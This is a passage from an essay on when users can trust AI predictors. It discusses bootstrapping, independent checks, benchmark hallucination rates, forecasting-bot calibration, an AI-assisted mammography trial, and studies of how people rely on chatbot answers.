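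### Counting a predictor's own outputs

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without any idea whether it is reliable. She sees that it reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. She combines the two beliefs and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nearly everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about the gauge. The clinician who deduced from each label that the label was correct, and then credited the classifier with a perfect record, did the same thing.

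Vogel used the case against reliabilism. If the gauge is in fact reliable, every step Roxanne takes also looks reliable, since she reads the dial correctly and reasons correctly from what she believes. A simple reliabilist theory therefore seems to imply that she comes to know her gauge is reliable.

Her method would give a score of 100 out of 100 even if the gauge were broken. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, so by Bayes' theorem her perfect score should not change her confidence that the gauge is reliable. Reliabilists can add a rule against methods that could never return an unfavourable result, but they then have to explain why a rule about evidence belongs in a theory about reliable processes.

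Chatbot users do much what Roxanne does with her gauge when they ask the chatbot whether its last answer was right. Asking the same question again in a new conversation is a little better, because the chatbot can fail this test. If it outputs two different doses, at least one is wrong. If it outputs the same dose ten times, the clinician has learned that the answer is stable, but it would also be stable if the model had learned a misprint. A second company's chatbot may output the same dose because it learned the same misprint from the same web page.

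An independent check establishes the fact without relying on the predictor. Someone who doubts a forecast of rain for tomorrow can wait and see whether it rains. A biopsy can confirm or refute a label on a scan, and a reference book can confirm or refute a dose. Testers can also mix in scans of patients whose diagnosis they already know.

A clinician who looks up only the answers that seem odd will miss convincing falsehoods. A hospital that performs biopsies only on patients with positive labels will learn the classifier's precision but not its recall, because it won't find the cases the classifier missed. Checking a random sample of all outputs avoids these problems. If 95 answers in a random sample of 100 are true, the long-run rate for answers of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%.

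Users can rely on checks that other people have done. A clinician who accepts a testing team's report is not bootstrapping, since the testers had their own access to the truth. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, want trust in AI sources to rest partly on competence that developers can demonstrate and on outputs that people can show to be false when they are. They also call for technical systems that record where information came from. This record would especially help the clinician, who could then check a particular answer instead of relying on the average accuracy of thousands of others.

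### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of language models designed by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI systems. The test had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering, with answers taken from authoritative sources. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident, because declining was better than being wrong. A separate model graded each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which the firm keeps private.

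Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, while *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

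It would be easy to read the first figure as meaning that 59% of the model's answers are false. To find out how many are false, one also needs to know how many questions the model gets right. If it answers a share *a* of all questions correctly, and answers a share *h* of the rest wrongly, the probability that a given answer is true is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*).

This leaves out the partly correct answers. If *a* is 0.5, the probability is about 63% when *h* is 0.59 and about 96% when *h* is 0.04.

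Published figures can replace the assumed 0.5 for several models. The first two rows of the table come from the version of the test that Artificial Analysis used in September 2026, as reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and the others come from the updated version it used in October.

| Model | Version of the test | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Probability that an answer is true |
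|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 63% | 51% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 50% | 15% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 48% | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 58% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | about 65% | 50% | about 79% |

The 65% for Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, follows from its overall score of 48, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If Astra answered 68% of the questions correctly, as the older Claude Fable 5.1 did on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, about 78% of the answers it gave were true.

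On the September version, GPT-6 Astra would have answered about 630 of 1,000 questions correctly and 189 wrongly, and Gemini 4 Argon about 500 correctly and 75 wrongly. A user who can easily check answers might prefer GPT-6 Astra because it gets more of them right, while a user who cannot check them has reason to prefer Gemini 4 Argon. This difference resembles the one between Palermos's two collectors.

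Real data on Gemini 4 Argon also show the generality problem. Its answers were true 87% of the time on one set of questions and 96% of the time on another. Neither figure necessarily applies to a clinician's questions, because the firm chose questions that only an expert could answer and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Jackson and colleagues warn that their comparisons between models may not carry over to questions of a different difficulty. They also found that models from three different companies led in the six fields they tested, so the best model overall may not be the best for medicine.

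The difficulty of the questions has the same effect here as the prevalence of a disease had on the classifier's labels. Suppose a model's hallucination rate is 59% on every subject. If it can answer 95% of questions about common drugs, about 97% of the answers it gives on them will be true. If it can answer only 10% of questions about obscure drugs, about 16% will be true. With a hallucination rate of 4%, about 74% of its answers on the obscure drugs would be true. A low rate therefore helps most where users are least able to tell whether the model has learned the answer. The real rate may vary by subject, which testers could find out by reporting it separately for each one.

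These records have improved quickly. When the firm first published its test in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so an answer from it was more likely to be false than true.

### Forecasts

A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 70% has not made a mistake if it stays dry. Testers therefore have to score many forecasts together, or compare forecasters with one another. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares professional forecasters with bots, programs that use language models to research a question and estimate probabilities. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question.

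On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. A gap of 0.26 points is roughly equivalent to the professionals giving that outcome a probability of 70% and the bots 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20.03 points, roughly equivalent to 70% against 57%.

The difference in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. But the teams may still have differed in skill. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so the professionals could have been better by as much as 70% against 66%, or the bots by a similar amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives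 some independent support. It reports roughly level results on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

How much this record helps a user depends on which bots it describes. A team of all 274 bots in the tournament did 12.08 points worse than the professionals, which is like 62% against 70%, and four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot. Someone who picks a forecasting bot without looking at its results is much like the person who took a thermometer from Goldman's box.

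### What a 70% forecast lets a user know

A forecaster is calibrated if events it forecasts at 70% happen 70% of the time, events it forecasts at 20% happen 20% of the time, and so on. Comparing a bot with professionals does not show how well calibrated it is.

Suppose a calibrated program puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, the user believes that it will rain, and it does. The user did not know that it would rain, since three in ten such forecasts are followed by a dry day. But a user with good evidence that the program is calibrated can know that rain is more likely than not, which is often enough to decide whether to take an umbrella. This also fits the suggestion, discussed in connection with Dretske, that an imperfect signal may carry the information that something is probable.

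It is less clear whether the user can also know that the chance of rain *is* 70%, because two calibrated forecasters can give different probabilities for the same day. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one program might forecast a 30% chance every day. Another might forecast 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, with rain falling on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Both programs are perfectly calibrated. A user of the first can learn that the chance is 30% given only the town's climate, but someone with access to the second can get a more informative forecast.

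A good score should therefore reward a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones, as well as for calibration. The Brier score, which rewards both, is the average over all the days of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A lower score is better. The first program scores 0.21 and the second 0.09.

Checking calibration takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated program forecasts 100 events at 70%, anywhere from 61 to 79 of them may well happen. Measuring the frequency to within two percentage points takes about 2,000 such forecasts. Even then, the average may hide differences between subjects. Suppose a program makes equally many 70% forecasts in sport and in politics, and they come true 90% of the time in sport and 50% of the time in politics. The program is calibrated overall, but a user who knows about the difference should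 not treat 70% as the probability in either subject.

### Testing people and programs together

Many people use a predictor's output alongside their own judgement, so its record when it works alone may not be the relevant one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of this combined use, in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading breast X-rays. In one group, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the other, an AI program marked suspicious areas and sorted the images by risk to decide whether one or two radiologists would read them.

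Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, with no increase in false alarms. To calculate recall, the researchers also had to count the cancers that screening missed, so they counted the women who were diagnosed between one screening and the next. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

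This is strong evidence about radiologists who use this program in this way. The women were assigned to groups at random, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the result. But the trial did not test the program alone, so a patient cannot use the result to judge how far to believe a label that no radiologist has reviewed. The trial also does not show how radiologists elsewhere would do with a different program, or with the same one if they paid less attention to the images.

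It also leaves open whether the radiologists improved on the program. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call it complementarity when a person and an AI system together make fewer errors than either would alone. They treat past complementarity as one indicator that the combination is a reliable process, which can help a patient decide whether to accept its results. It cannot be the only indicator, because an incompetent doctor and a bad program can make slightly fewer errors together than either would alone and still be unreliable. The combination can also do well on average but worse for a particular group of patients.

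Ferrario and colleagues also point out that people can measure complementarity only once they know the correct answers. A radiologist looking at an image does not yet know whether the program is right, so a record of past cases does not settle the disagreements between doctor and program that Hatherley described.

### Whether reliance follows accuracy

As Ferrario and colleagues describe it, people rely appropriately on a system if they follow it when they were wrong and it is right, and ignore it when they were right and it is wrong. Experiments suggest this is difficult. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. These losses tended to occur when the AI was better than the people. When the people were better, working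 with the AI tended to improve their performance. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when a program is wrong.

The way a chatbot's answer is written affects how much people believe it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers rewrote the explanations so that the wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer.

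Sunnie Kim and colleagues report an experiment with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot also supplied sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

The difference matters because, in Iizuka's model, users of an unreliable source depend on being selective. An explanation that makes every answer more convincing does not make users more selective, but a cited source can, because it gives them something to check that does not depend on the chatbot. A contradiction shows even users who check nothing that something is wrong.

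These experiments were short and gave people little chance to learn how a system tends to behave, so they may underestimate how well a clinician who has seen a year of labels and biopsies can judge its labels. But experience helps only if clinicians learn the outcomes. A hospital could test its own clinicians by mixing scans with known diagnoses into their ordinary work, including some that the classifier labels wrongly, and counting how often they accept the correct labels and how often the wrong ones.
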